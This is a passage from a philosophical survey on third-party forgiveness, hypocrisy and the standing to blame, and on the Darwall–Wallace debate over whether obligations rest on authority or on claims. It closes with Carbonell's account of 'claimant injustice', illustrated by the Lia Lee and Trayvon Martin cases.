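Walker (2013), in *Third Parties and the Social Scaffolding of Forgiveness*, agrees with Pettigrove that people who were not wronged can feel resentment. She thinks people resent violations of all sorts of norms, including norms about hairstyles and talking too loudly. But she says his argument ends in a stalemate, because someone can agree that the neighbour gets over his anger, makes up with the landlord and thinks better of him, and still deny that this is forgiveness.

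Walker starts instead from the damage a serious wrong does. Wrongdoers usually can't repair all of it, even if they apologise and make amends. Drawing on the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, Walker says that a victim who forgives agrees to absorb the rest without demanding anything more. Other people don't have the victim's losses to absorb, so when they offer forgiveness, it "hangs somewhere between incoherence and insult".

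This explains well why forgiving is hard, and why a victim may be furious to learn that someone else has forgiven the wrongdoer. It is less clear that it explains why forgiveness is the victim's to give. Suppose the neighbour lets the tenant sleep on his sofa for a month and pays for her meals. He then bears much of the burden of the broken promise, perhaps more than she does. Walker allows that harm can spread to people close to a victim, so she might count him as a secondary victim. But the landlord promised him nothing, and bearing that burden doesn't let him waive what the landlord owes the tenant. Who can waive it depends more on whom the landlord wronged than on who bore the burden.

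*In Defense of Third-Party Forgiveness* (MacLachlan, 2017) begins with a true story from the radio programme *This American Life*. A teacher called Sophia was very hard on a troubled student, Robert, keeping him after school and punishing him daily. He failed to graduate, fell in with violent people and was shot dead a year later. His best friend Lilly, who had blamed Sophia, eventually gave her a note saying that Robert had come to feel grateful to her for caring enough to hold him accountable. Sophia kept the note in her wallet and felt that it had lifted years of guilt.

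MacLachlan thinks Lilly forgave Sophia for what Sophia had done to Robert, who was dead and could not forgive her himself. People have since tried to get around this difficulty with technology. In an Arizona court, for example, an AI likeness of a dead man voiced forgiveness of his killer. MacLachlan holds that a third party can forgive if she has a suitable connection with the victim or the wrongdoer and has made a real effort to see things from that person's point of view. This rules out strangers who mail forgiveness to a murderer they know only from the news.

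The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because the note was about what *Robert* had felt. The same thoughts would probably have comforted Sophia just as much if a stranger had found them in his diary and passed them on. Lilly may well have forgiven Sophia too, but it is hard to tell how much of Sophia's relief came from that.

MacLachlan has a better argument about refusing to forgive. When a victim keeps forgiving someone who repeatedly mistreats her, her friends can support her by refusing to forgive him. MacLachlan argues that their refusal means much less if they couldn't have forgiven him in the first place. Walker could answer that they would still be refusing to make peace with him, which is significant whatever we call it.

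Chaplin gives fewer people the standing to forgive, normally only victims and those close to them. In one of her cases, Mayra decides to forgive an ex who treated her badly, while her friend Anna, out of loyalty, goes on holding it against him. This seems quite proper. But when Phoebe sees a television report about Tiger Woods's infidelity and says she doesn't think she will be able to forgive him, she seems wrong to think that forgiving him is up to her.

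Opponents of third-party forgiveness often say that people like Anna are victims themselves, because what hurts a friend hurts them. Chaplin replies that this misunderstands what such friends are concerned about. Suppose your partner's sister reveals an embarrassing secret of his at a party. If she apologises to you but not to him, you probably won't forgive her, because you are angry about what she did to *him*. Chaplin also thinks that people close to a victim should normally wait for the victim to forgive first.

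These philosophers largely agree that a third party's forgiveness doesn't replace the victim's. MacLachlan says that a third party can forgive alongside the victim or when the victim does not, but never in the victim's place. Scarre, in *Who Is Entitled to Forgive?*, accepts that outsiders may sometimes forgive on their own account, but holds that forgiving on a victim's behalf always usurps a right that she can't give away. Chaplin leaves open an exception for a victim who explicitly appoints someone to forgive for her. So if the neighbour forgives the landlord, they may be on good terms again, but the tenant can still resent him, demand an apology and take him to court. Whether the neighbour has "really" forgiven him depends largely on whether forgiving means having a change of heart, which anyone can do, or giving up a complaint, which only the person with the complaint can do.

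### Losing the standing to blame

Fritz and Miller point out that people who lack standing can still blame, but they can't forgive. In their example, Emeko has cheated on his wife, Kimiko, who can't bring herself to forgive him. He begs a bartender to forgive him instead, and the bartender says he does. Emeko is still unforgiven, even if the bartender sincerely believes he has the right to forgive him. But when Emeko's friend Zane reproaches him, Zane does blame him, even though Zane has cheated on his own partner and never showed remorse. Emeko can object that Zane has no business blaming him, but he can't deny that Zane has done so.

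Hohfeld's distinction between powers and privileges helps to explain this. Radzik, in a 2023 chapter also called *The Standing to Forgive*, treats the standing to forgive as a normative power. Someone who tries to use a power he doesn't have changes nothing. If the neighbour tells the landlord that he is released from his promise, the landlord is still bound by it. Fritz and Miller treat the standing to blame as a privilege, or at least as something a privilege requires. Someone who lacks the privilege to blame can still blame, but has a duty not to.

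The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noted that people can answer a critic in three ways. They can deny that they did it, they can offer a justification or an excuse, or they can ask what entitles this critic to condemn them. Only the third doesn't dispute the accusation, and Cohen thought it took two main forms, "Look who's talking" and "You're involved in it yourself". The landlord could say "Look who's talking" if the neighbour had switched off his own lodger's heating last winter. He could say "You're involved in it yourself" if the neighbour had suggested the idea to him.

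Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, thinks that both answers amount to the same complaint. If the neighbour had forced the landlord to switch off the heating, the landlord wouldn't be responsible, so there would be nothing to blame him for. If the neighbour only encouraged him, the neighbour is disqualified because he evidently doesn't care much about keeping tenants warm. On Todd's view, a shopkeeper who innocently sold the landlord a timer for the boiler can blame him as much as anyone, whereas Cohen thought that being involved could disqualify a critic even if he had done nothing wrong.

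Todd distinguishes both complaints from the complaint about meddling. In his example, two friends notice that Ian keeps interrupting his partner, Ira. One friend, Julius, never does this sort of thing, but the other, Keegan, does it all the time. Ian may be entitled to tell either friend to mind his own business, but he can ask only Keegan, "Who are you to blame me?" Julius lacks standing with Ian, so he should keep his indignation to himself. Keegan lacks what Todd calls standing "with morality", and isn't entitled even to feel indignant.

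Meddling can be unfair to the victim as well as to the wrongdoer. If the tenant is quietly negotiating with the landlord and the neighbour denounces him, the tenant may lose her chance to settle the matter in her own way.

Wallace argues that hypocrites lose the standing to blame because they treat themselves as more important than other people. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism, and the hypocrite protects this interest in his own case while attacking it in other people's. Fritz and Miller (2019), in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, think this is nearly right but leaves out unspoken blame. If the neighbour silently fumes at the landlord, he does the landlord no harm, yet he is still being hypocritical.

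They begin instead with the neighbour's dispositions. He is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for leaving people in the cold, and he has no good reason for the difference. They argue that he thereby rejects the equality of persons with respect to this norm. People's right to blame one another comes from that equality, so he forfeits the right, though only for this norm.

Fritz and Miller think people can have the right to blame others even if they aren't good themselves. In January 2019 a fire cut the power to a federal jail in Brooklyn, and the warden did not restore it for a week, in bitterly cold weather. Prisoners who had committed crimes still had a right to be angry with him.

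The last step of their argument is the hardest to accept, because people don't usually lose a right by rejecting what it rests on. Someone who thinks women are inferior to men rejects the equality of persons, but he keeps his own rights to speak freely and to be safe from assault, even though those rights presumably rest on equality too. Fritz and Miller need to explain why the right to blame is easier to lose.

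On the legal philosopher Ori Herstein's view, the landlord gains little if the neighbour has lost his standing. Herstein thinks that when someone lacks the standing to tell you what to do, you may set their intervention aside without weighing it, even if it is sound. The landlord would then not have to answer to the neighbour, but he would still have to think about the tenant's cold flat and his own promise, because those reasons never depended on the neighbour.

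### Sceptics about standing

The philosopher Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. People are often petty, mean or arrogant when they blame, and nobody says that they have lost their standing. She sees no reason to treat hypocrisy differently, and thinks that we can learn from morally corrupt critics as well as from pure ones. The neighbour's rebuke serves its purpose if it makes the landlord realise that he has behaved badly.

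Fritz and Miller reply to Bell with their argument about equality. Unlike a hypocrite, a petty or arrogant critic may hold himself to the same petty standard as everyone else. Even if this difference doesn't show that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame, it identifies something wrong with hypocritical blame in particular.

Matt King, another sceptic, doubts that standing is a single thing that people have or lack. As Fritz and Miller report, he argues that it can't be a privilege, because meddling and hypocrisy work in opposite ways. Only a few people close to the wrongdoer may blame him for a private fault, whereas nearly everyone except hypocrites may blame him for one that isn't private. A privilege also usually exempts someone from a general duty, and there is no general duty not to blame wrongdoers. King's own explanation is that meddlers and hypocrites are paying attention to the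 wrong things, as the neighbour is when he should be thinking about his own lodger.

Fritz and Miller answer that many privileges, such as the freedom to speak one's mind, aren't exceptions to any rule. They suggest that everyone starts out with a right to blame, which is defeated in some cases by hypocrisy and in others by other people's privacy. They call this reply tentative. On their account, having "standing" just means that nothing has defeated this right, so King could accept most of the reply and still say that the word adds little.

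An anonymous referee raised a simpler objection with Todd, that Keegan's indignation at Ian may be fine and his only fault is that he isn't indignant with himself. Todd replies with the example of a colleague who never answers emails on time and never feels bad about it. This already annoys you, but you will be more annoyed if he tells you off for answering late. Todd concludes that the telling-off must be objectionable in itself, on top of the missing self-criticism. The referee could respond that it annoys you more because it reminds you how little he criticises himself, and that annoyance alone can't show whether he had a right to complain.

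I think the sceptics are right about criticism that gives information, but their case is weaker for demands. If the neighbour tells the landlord that the tenant can see her breath indoors, it makes no difference how the neighbour treated his own lodger. But if the neighbour says, "Explain yourself to me," the landlord can reasonably ask why he should, when the neighbour never explained himself to anyone. Feinberg drew the same distinction between claiming that an umbrella is yours and claiming the umbrella. The philosopher Cristina Roadevin makes a similar point about an unfaithful husband who demands an apology for his wife's affair. In her view, he has to make amends to her for his own infidelity before he can demand that she make amends for hers. A sceptic may still say that both of them should apologise.

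Hypocrites might seem to be an exception to Darwall's claim that everyone has representative authority. Darwall answers in a footnote that even if they are, blame still presupposes an authority that everyone has unless they have failed to comply with the same demand themselves. People could then lose representative authority, at least for particular wrongs.

The tenant may be a hypocrite too. *Forgiving the Mote in Your Sister's Eye* describes a partner who offers to forgive you for neglecting her, when she has done you a much greater wrong. You might admit the neglect and still dismiss the offer, because she is in no position to make it. If the tenant once left a lodger of her own without heating and never regretted it, the landlord might fairly refuse to be lectured or forgiven by her. But he promised her the heating, and nothing she did to her lodger releases him from that promise. He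 would still have to switch the heating back on, even if everyone who knew about it had done the same thing.

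## Does an obligation depend on anyone's authority to demand it?

The landlord had to keep the heating on from the moment he made his promise, even if the tenant never mentioned it again. If she tells him in January to switch it back on, she seems to be reminding him of an obligation he already has. The man on the bus also ought to have moved his boot before anyone spoke. These cases are awkward for Darwall, who thinks moral obligations depend on what people have the authority to demand.

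Orders work differently, because a private has no obligation to do ten push-ups until the sergeant orders him to. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority* describes giving an order as using a normative power.

Darwall's critics therefore pose a dilemma. If the tenant's demand works like the sergeant's order and creates the landlord's reason to heat the flat, then he had no such reason until she made it. If she only points out a reason he already had, then anyone who knew about the promise could do the same, and her authority doesn't explain why he must keep it.

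The philosopher R. Jay Wallace made this objection in a 2007 comment on Darwall's book. Ariel Zylberman, who holds a similar view, later called the first half of it the Problem of Antecedence. *Moral Obligation* (Schaab 2022) gives their main example, the obligation not to enslave anyone. People had this obligation even where nobody demanded that they comply, and it seems to be what entitles us to make the demand. The worry remains even if people only ever demand the right things, because they would sometimes fail to demand them, and the obligations would still hold.

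### Demands that nobody has to voice

Darwall agrees that the landlord had his obligation before anyone spoke. He points out that if rights consisted in the demands people actually make, you would have no right to have others keep off your feet until you told them to. On his view, the right depends on your authority to demand this, whether or not you use it.

If you borrow money until the first of March, you must repay it on that day even if the lender says nothing. But if nobody had been entitled to ask for the money back, it would have been a gift. The lender's entitlement is part of what makes it a loan. Darwall thinks the authority to demand is part of moral obligation in the same way. Wallace could accept all of this and say that the lender is entitled to ask *because* you owe her the money.

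Darwall also has to explain which demands people have the authority to make. His answer resembles the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. For Darwall, a demand is "in force", spoken or not, if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that would warrant it. This raises the second half of the dilemma again, because if a principle settles what the landlord must do, the tenant seems only to be telling him what the principle requires.

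Schaab defends Darwall by comparing making demands to playing chess. The rules of chess make castling possible as well as regulating it, whereas a speed limit only regulates driving. Without the rules, a player would only be sliding bits of wood about. Schaab thinks the conditions a demand must meet are also rules of this kind, so a sergeant who violates them has failed to make a demand at all, at least in the sense that matters to Darwall. So when the tenant makes a valid demand, she is not appealing to a principle outside the practice of making demands.

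The rules of chess also define what it is to be a player. Schaab suggests that being a person is like holding an office, and that anyone who holds it counts as making certain demands all the time. On this view, everyone counts as demanding not to be enslaved, including a slave who is too frightened to protest.

Schaab's account stretches the word "demand" a long way, since even the slave owner makes the demand simply by being a person. If people make a demand whatever they say, think or feel, it is hard to see how this account differs from Wallace's view that the obligation existed all along.

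Schaab draws one conclusion that Wallace would reject, that there would be no obligations if nobody ever made demands, because people keep the practice going by actually making them. In Feinberg's Nowheresville, a careless driver does not wrong the driver he hits. On Schaab's reading of Darwall, if nobody there blames anyone either, the careless driver has not even violated a moral obligation. It seems more natural to say that both drivers have failed to notice something about how they may treat each other.

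A related dispute is whether the tenant's authority to demand heating gives the landlord an extra reason to leave it on. He already knows that she will be cold without it and that he promised to prevent this. According to Darwall, these facts are what make him blameworthy if he switches it off, but the wrongness of doing so is a further reason not to. *Compunction, Buck-Passing, and Moral Reasons*, a reply to Darwall, objects to treating blame and action differently. Compunction, the uneasy sense that one shouldn't do something, is a reactive attitude, as blame is. If the cold and the promise are the landlord's whole reason to feel compunction, it is unclear why he should need another reason to leave the heating on. On this view, the tenant's authority could still explain why he must answer to her, but it would not add to his reasons for keeping her warm.

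### Claims without authority

Wallace's own theory reverses the order of explanation. In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), he argues that moral requirements are "constitutively connected to claims that others have against us". On this view, the landlord must heat the flat because the tenant has a claim to heating. Her authority to insist and complain comes from that claim, which she would have even if she never did either.

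Wallace calls this a relational account. His model is a promise to read a friend's book manuscript over the summer, which gives you an obligation to your friend and your friend a claim against you. He thinks all of what he calls interpersonal morality has this structure, including our obligations to people we have never met. In APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he says that strangers on a pavement have a claim that you not block their way, although you never promised them anything. He also thinks we owe future generations a habitable planet.

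Many philosophers think that people can owe each other things only if they already have some connection, such as a friendship or a past favour. Kumar's (2020) review of Wallace's book, *The Moral Nexus*, explains why Wallace disagrees. You wrong a stranger if you step on her gouty toe, and Wallace doesn't think it helps to say that you were already connected as fellow human beings. He concludes that having a claim on another person is a basic moral relation, which we can describe but can't explain in terms of anything else.

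Wallace's main argument is that this relation explains several otherwise puzzling features of obligation. For example, when the landlord plans his winter budget, he should treat the heating as settled, not weigh it against a new car. Wallace thinks this is because someone else has a claim to the heating, so the decision isn't the landlord's to reconsider.

The relation also explains why the landlord may not break his promise to the tenant even if it would lead other landlords to keep theirs. If keeping promises were merely valuable, he ought to want as much of it as possible. Some philosophers answer that we should "honour" this value and not try to maximise it, but Wallace says this only names what needs explaining. On Wallace's account, the landlord's tenant has a claim against him, while the other tenants have claims against their own landlords.

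The same relation explains why the landlord's conduct is the tenant's business. He ignored her claim, so she has grounds to resent him. If he had only failed to do what was best, he would have made a mistake, but she would have no special reason to take it personally.

Wallace thinks that what people can claim depends on their interests, and he is attracted to a version of Scanlon's method for working this out. You compare the strongest objection anyone has to allowing an act with the strongest objection anyone has to forbidding it. Tenants have a serious objection to a principle that lets landlords break such promises to save money, because people need to be able to rely on promises about their homes. Landlords have a weaker objection to forbidding this, so the tenant has a claim. Her claim differs from her interest in being warm, since she might have a strong interest in a holiday in Spain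 without any claim that the landlord pay for it.

Lewis (2019), in *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace*, doubts that claims cover everything people expect of one another. In Lewis's example, you ask a friend to come on a week's walking holiday, and he declines because he would like to spend his leave with some new friends. He has done nothing wrong and you don't blame him, but you may still feel let down and think he should make it up to you. Your disappointment is about how he treated *you*, yet you had no claim to his company. Darwall's later category of attitudes of the heart fits this case better, though Wallace could say that he only set out to explain obligations.

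Kumar doubts that every obligation corresponds to someone's claim. Well-off people ought to help those in poverty, but they can usually choose whom to help and how. Wallace says that each person in need has a claim that each well-off person do a fair share, though none of them has a claim to be the one helped. Kumar doubts that someone who gives nothing thereby wrongs every poor person in the world. He thinks people in need can still hold her accountable, because nobody could justify to them a principle that excused her. If he is right, people can be accountable for a wrong that violates nobody's claim, and Wallace can't explain accountability by claims alone.

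Kumar raises a similar problem about a woman deciding whether to take a safe, free drug for six months before conceiving. If she conceives now, her child may well be born with serious impairments. If she waits, she will have a different child. Many people think it would be wrong of her not to wait, but it is hard to say that the child has a claim that she should have waited, since he would never have existed if she had. Kumar thinks we can better explain what is wrong if we don't insist on finding someone she has wronged.

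### What it means to owe something

Darwall thinks Wallace has the order backwards, because nobody can explain what it is to owe something *to* someone without mentioning accountability. He assumes that every evaluative idea is about which attitude we have reason to take. Something is credible if there is reason to believe it, and desirable if there is reason to desire it. He argues that the attitude that goes with wronging someone is resentment. On his account, to say that the landlord owes the tenant heating is to say that she would be justified in resenting him if he cut it off without an excuse, and such resentment presupposes her authority to demand the heating.

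Wallace accepts much of this. He had argued in an earlier book that people hold others to demands through resentment and blame, and Darwall says he came to the idea partly through Wallace's work. They disagree about the authority of people who were not wronged. Wallace gave the example of his own indignation at Robert Mugabe's treatment of Zimbabwean dissidents. He wrote that Mugabe's reason to treat them humanely did not come from Wallace's authority to demand it. If anyone's authority is at issue, he wrote, "it is surely the authority of Mugabe's political opponents".

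Darwall replies with a dilemma of his own. Suppose the stranger who read about the landlord in the paper blames him. If the stranger has no authority to make demands of the landlord, he is either telling the landlord that he has done wrong or just trying to push him around. But people go on blaming someone who already knows he has done wrong, and they don't think of their blame as mere pressure. Darwall concludes that the stranger must be claiming an authority that everyone shares.

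Wallace's book suggests a position between these options. As Lewis explains, Wallace thinks that when third parties blame a wrongdoer, they take up the standpoint of the person he wronged and resent the wrong vicariously. On this view, the stranger does more than state a fact, but his blame depends on the tenant's claim, not on any authority of his own.

This works well for the heating but is harder to apply to the magnificent tree that nobody visits. If the landlord cuts it down, the stranger may be just as indignant, but there is no victim whose standpoint he could take. Wallace allows that disregard for natural beauty is a moral defect in a broad sense of "moral", but he leaves such cases outside the part of morality he wants to explain. Darwall can say that the stranger holds the landlord to a demand in both cases.

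Darwall's argument from resentment is less decisive. Even if people owe each other something exactly when resentment would be justified, that doesn't settle which explains the other. A straight-sided figure has three sides exactly when it has three angles, but that doesn't make the angles more basic. Wallace can say that the tenant may resent the landlord because he violated her claim. To rule this out, Darwall would have to show that we can't understand her claim without already thinking of her as someone who may hold him to it.

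### Schaab's comparison

Schaab asks whether Darwall's and Wallace's theories can explain why obligations settle what to do, apply to a particular person and make that person accountable. He argues that only Darwall's can.

According to Schaab, Wallace can't explain obligation by pointing out that promises have all of these features, because a promise creates an obligation and so is an example of what he has to explain. He needs to say what it is for something to be owed *to* a person without assuming that it is obligatory, and then show how being owed makes it obligatory.

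Schaab thinks the most promising way to do this is to distinguish two kinds of relation. One kind, such as being smarter than someone, can hold between two people who have never thought about each other. In the other, two people deal with each other as "I" and "you". If having a claim meant being in a position to make one, as Feinberg thought, then recognising the tenant's claim would mean seeing her as someone who can address you. But Wallace and Zylberman say that people have claims before anyone is in a position to make them. Schaab thinks this turns claims into mere facts about people, which an outside observer could note.

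Schaab compares this with Frances Kamm's view that rights reflect the importance of persons. Kamm wrote that if you were honest with a person you must not harm, you would tell her, "it's nothing personal, there's nothing between us, but you're really something". Schaab thinks Wallace's theory leads to the same view, although Wallace wanted to put the relation between people at the centre of morality.

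Schaab also doesn't think that interests can explain what a claim is. Wallace might say that we just see which interests give people claims, but this doesn't explain what a claim is. Or he could use Scanlon's method and compare people's objections to different principles. Schaab replies that this will produce claims only if we already treat each objection as a particular person's complaint, and not just as information about what would be bad for her, which would assume what the method was supposed to explain.

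He concludes that anyone who wants to know what makes obligations special should prefer Darwall's account, but he doesn't argue that it is the better theory overall.

Schaab's criticism of Wallace is strong, but Darwall is open to a similar one, because he explains authority only within his circle of definitions. If Wallace may not take claims as basic, it isn't obvious that Darwall may take authority as basic. Darwall can more easily explain why people may blame those who break their obligations, because his starting point includes accountability. Wallace can more easily explain the landlord's obligation before anyone complains, and obligations to infants, who can't complain at all. He can say that they have claims, whereas Darwall has to rely on demands that nobody makes aloud.

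### Valuable relationships and useful rules

Other philosophers think that both authority and claims have a further explanation. Paletta (2013), in *How to Overcome Strawson's Point*, defends an explanation that starts from value. Darwall had argued that no value could give anyone the authority to hold others accountable, because to call something valuable is to say what would make the world better. Paletta replies that some values, which he calls second-personal values, are not about the state of the world. His main example is the ideal of acting in ways that you can justify to other people.

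If the landlord cares about this ideal, he will want to be able to justify himself to this tenant, rather than to increase the amount of justified behaviour in the world. He won't think he can make up for having no answer to her by encouraging two other landlords to explain themselves to their tenants. This explains why her question "How could you do that?" matters in a way that a report of the temperature does not.

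It is less clear why he must answer the tenant if he doesn't care about the ideal. If living by it is only admirable, he is missing something worthwhile, but she may have no more right to insist on it than the parents had to insist on broccoli. If the ideal already includes the thought that she is *entitled* to a justification, it assumes the standing it is meant to explain. Paletta may not mind, since a value that includes people's standing would still show what is good about respecting that standing. But Darwall could then accept the value without giving up his circle.

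Wallace also uses the value of relationships, but to explain why other people's claims are worth caring about, not why they have them. Kumar reports that, for Wallace, respecting someone's claim is a valuable way of recognising her as a person, even if she never does the same for you.

Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, offer a simpler explanation of the tenant's standing. She knows better than anyone how cold the flat is and whether she minds, and she has the most reason to follow the matter up. If any passer-by could release the landlord from his promise, it would be worthless to her, and if any passer-by could demand compensation, nobody would make promises. So it makes sense to have rules that give her these powers and let other people only criticise.

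Darwall usually replies that a useful rule gives us a reason to *want* people to have authority but doesn't give it to them. Lott (2015), in *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, argues that this reply confuses being right to set up a practice with having a right to set it up. People needed no special authority to begin the practice of promising; it was enough that they did well to begin it, because it lets them rely on one another. Once the practice exists, its rules give the tenant her standing, and she needn't mention its benefits when she complains. Lott finds neither of two ways to strengthen Darwall's argument convincing. Miller adds that consequentialists can use Strawson's account of resentment and blame, since they too need to explain how people hold one another to useful rules.

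Darwall can still object that the landlord wouldn't owe the heating *to* the tenant. This may make no difference in everyday life, but suppose tenants' complaints caused so much bad feeling that everyone would be better off if only a housing inspector could make them. On the consequentialist view, the best rules would then take away the tenant's standing to complain. Darwall and Wallace would say that she still had it. Wallace thinks people are drawn to consequentialism because it counts everyone's interests equally, but he would rather treat those interests as grounds for each person's claims.

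A more sceptical reply is that obligations are only reasons. According to the University of Passau's *Neuerscheinung zur deliberativen Signifikanz moralischer Pflichten*, Lukas Naegeli argues that philosophers who trace obligations back to reasons can either explain why obligations seem to rule out some options from the start or dismiss that appearance as an illusion. Someone who takes this view could also treat a moral demand as a forceful way of drawing attention to reasons, which would require no special authority.

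### The right objection from the wrong speaker

Suppose the stranger writes to the landlord: "You promised your tenant heating all winter. She is freezing. Switch it back on and apologise to her." The stranger is right about all of this, but the tenant didn't ask for the letter and doesn't know about it.

Darwall gives authority a larger role than Wallace does, but he also grants the stranger more of it. In his view, the landlord is answerable to the stranger as a member of the moral community, though not in the way he is answerable to the tenant. If the writer is instead the neighbour who left his own lodger in the cold, he may have lost even the authority he shared with other members of that community. In Wallace's view, the stranger has no independent authority to lose, but the landlord's reason to heat the flat doesn't depend on it.

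The stranger also can't tell from the newspaper whether his objection is still correct. The tenant may have released the landlord from his promise that morning because she is going to her sister's. On every view that gives her that power, she can make the stranger's letter incorrect with one phone call, and he can do nothing to make it correct again.

The table assumes that she has not released him.

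| View | Why the landlord must heat the flat | What the stranger's letter does | What is missing because the tenant didn't send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands create obligations, as orders do | Someone with authority has told him to | Nothing, unless the stranger has that authority | The obligation itself, if the tenant has said nothing |
| Darwall | People have the authority to demand it | Holds him to a demand already in force | The tenant's individual authority to insist, or to hold him answerable to her |
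| Wallace | The tenant has a claim to it | Tells him of her claim and expresses resentment on her behalf | A complaint from the person with the claim, but no part of his reason to act |
| Paletta's second-personal values | He could not justify switching it off to her | Reminds him that he has no good answer to give her | The chance to justify himself to the person he let down |
| Useful rules | The best rules require him to keep such promises | Whatever the rules allow outsiders to do | Only the powers that it is useful to reserve for her |
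| Obligations are only reasons | He promised, and she will be cold | Draws his attention to those reasons | Nothing, except what she knows and the stranger doesn't |

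## When people with standing are not heard

The stranger's letter may get the heating switched back on even if the tenant's own complaints have failed. Suppose the tenant rings the landlord, reminds him of his promise and tells him to keep it. He replies kindly that money is tight for everyone and he'll see what he can do. He has mistaken her demand for a plea. He still owes her the heating, and she has as much authority over him as before, but she hasn't managed to hold him to his promise.

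Darwall would say the tenant's demand is valid whether or not her landlord accepts it. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020), in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, would instead ground the legitimacy of moral norms in the demands that people actually make of one another and recognise. On that view, the tenant's claim would seem to grow weaker the less her landlord listened.

### Demands taken for something else

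In *Social Constraints on Moral Address*, Carbonell (2019) argues that some people often can't hold others responsible, although they have the standing to do so, because the people they address don't treat them as entitled to make claims. Philosophers who ask who belongs to the moral community have mostly asked instead whom we can hold responsible, and have looked at psychopaths, addicts and young children.

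Her main example comes from Anne Fadiman's book *The Spirit Catches You and You Fall Down* (1997). Nao Kao Lee and Foua Yang were Hmong refugees from Laos who lived in Merced, California, and spoke no English. Their daughter Lia, born in 1982, began having severe seizures as a baby. Her parents took her to the emergency room and tried the drugs her doctors prescribed, but changed or stopped them when they didn't seem to work or had bad side effects. Without telling the parents, the physician in charge asked a judge to put Lia in foster care, and she didn't come home for nearly a year.

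When officers arrived to take Lia, her father did not protest to them. He threatened their interpreter, a Hmong woman he saw as their accomplice. Carbonell thinks he kept quiet in front of the officers because he expected them to ignore any objection, whereas he could still address the interpreter as an equal. Nearly everyone Fadiman interviewed, including many American doctors who knew the case, thought removing Lia was an unjustified overreaction.

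When Lia was four, she suffered a brain injury. Hospital staff tried to tell her father that she was dying, but he thought they were planning to kill her, or at least hoping she would die. He picked her up and headed for the stairwell, pulling out her feeding tube on the way. According to Carbonell, he was blaming the staff for their callousness and protecting his daughter, but they saw an irrational and possibly dangerous act of defiance. Lia's parents cared for her at home for another twenty-six years.

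Carbonell finds two obstacles in this story. People with more power may not recognise someone's standing, so they ignore his demand or take it for ignorance or stubbornness. Or he may have good reason to expect this, and so say nothing, or complain so half-heartedly that he is unlikely to succeed. Neither obstacle requires anyone to believe he is inferior. The Lees and their doctors shared no language and few ideas about illness; one doctor remarked that the Hmong had no word for the pancreas. Carbonell thinks this might have been enough to defeat the parents' complaints even without the racism that Fadiman also found in the town.

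Darwall's felicity conditions rule out addressing demands to small children. Carbonell points out that a competent adult may be able to recognise a demand but fail to recognise it because of who is speaking. She therefore adds the condition that the listener must recognise the speaker's equal standing, or the demand misfires.

That condition seems too strong. A landlord who says, "I don't take orders from tenants," understands that his tenant is making a demand. If her demand misfired just because he denied her standing, a bigot could say that no one he despised had ever made a demand of him. It would be better to reserve "misfire" for failures of uptake, where the listener doesn't recognise that someone has made a claim, or what kind of claim it is. The staff who watched Lia's father leave apparently didn't realise he was accusing them of anything. Someone who hears an accusation and dismisses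 it because of the accuser's race also does the accuser an injustice, but the accuser has still made his accusation.

### Claimant injustice

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of their own experience because society lacks the concepts for it, as happened to women whose employers harassed them before sexual harassment had a name.

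Carbonell thinks that the Lees may have suffered both but that neither explains what happened when the officers came. The officers had already decided to take Lia and weren't asking her father what was true, so his credibility hardly mattered. They failed to see him as someone who could make a claim on them. Carbonell calls this claimant injustice, which occurs when prejudice or inequality undermines a person's ability to make moral claims and hold others responsible. It can overlap with testimonial injustice. If the police don't believe a victim who reports a crime, for example, she can't hold the offender to account.

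People who suffer claimant injustice have what Carbonell calls second-class moral citizenship. The doctors held Lia's parents responsible for the medicine she missed, but her parents could not hold anyone responsible for taking her away.

Carbonell's other case is the death of Trayvon Martin, a Black seventeen-year-old who was visiting his father in a gated community in Florida in 2012. As Martin walked back from a shop, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, George Zimmerman, reported him to the emergency services as suspicious and followed him, against the dispatcher's advice. A friend on the phone to Martin testified that he asked, "What are you following me for?" and moments later said, "Get off, get off!" Zimmerman shot him dead during a physical struggle. A jury acquitted Zimmerman of second-degree murder.

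Carbonell considers the moment when Martin realised that a man was following him, leaving aside whether the shooting was lawful self-defence. Martin was entitled to an explanation, and he asked for one. She argues that the outcome shows Zimmerman didn't recognise Martin's standing to ask. But the outcome doesn't show this, because Zimmerman could have understood the question as a demand for an explanation and refused to give one. She argues more convincingly that Martin had good reason to think a stranger would interpret whatever he said or did uncharitably, so making any demand was risky for him.

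One worry Carbonell answers is that if standing depended on recognition, oppressors could take it away by refusing to recognise it. She replies that people have moral standing whether or not anyone recognises it, perhaps because of their dignity or their competence, and that only address needs two parties.

Carbonell accepts that a person who keeps quiet because nobody will listen may be fully justified in her resentment. Such a person foresees that her words won't count as a demand to whoever hears them. Her silence is therefore more than a prudent judgment that complaining won't help her, which is all it would be if she feared retaliation.

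Carbonell also considers whether feminist philosophers have already covered this, since they have long written about oppression and responsibility. She thinks they have mostly asked whether oppression damages people's ability to answer for their own actions, for example by destroying their sense of self-worth. Claimant injustice doesn't have to damage anything in the victim. A prisoner may be sure of his own worth and still know that the guards won't recognise any claim he makes.

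People who are ignored can protest. The police arrested Zimmerman only after large public demonstrations. Carbonell accepts that a protest can be a successful demand, but she thinks something has already gone wrong when one family needs thousands of people beside them to make their demand. Some protests also make matters worse. If prisoners riot over a real injustice, the public may take the riot as further proof that prisoners don't deserve a hearing.

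### Claims from the enslaved

In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives protest a larger role. She argues that appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome the moral biases of Americans who defended slavery, who could accept the principle and dispute how it applied. Many of them wrote that slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath account of one of her lectures, describes John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who felt no scruples about his work and looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

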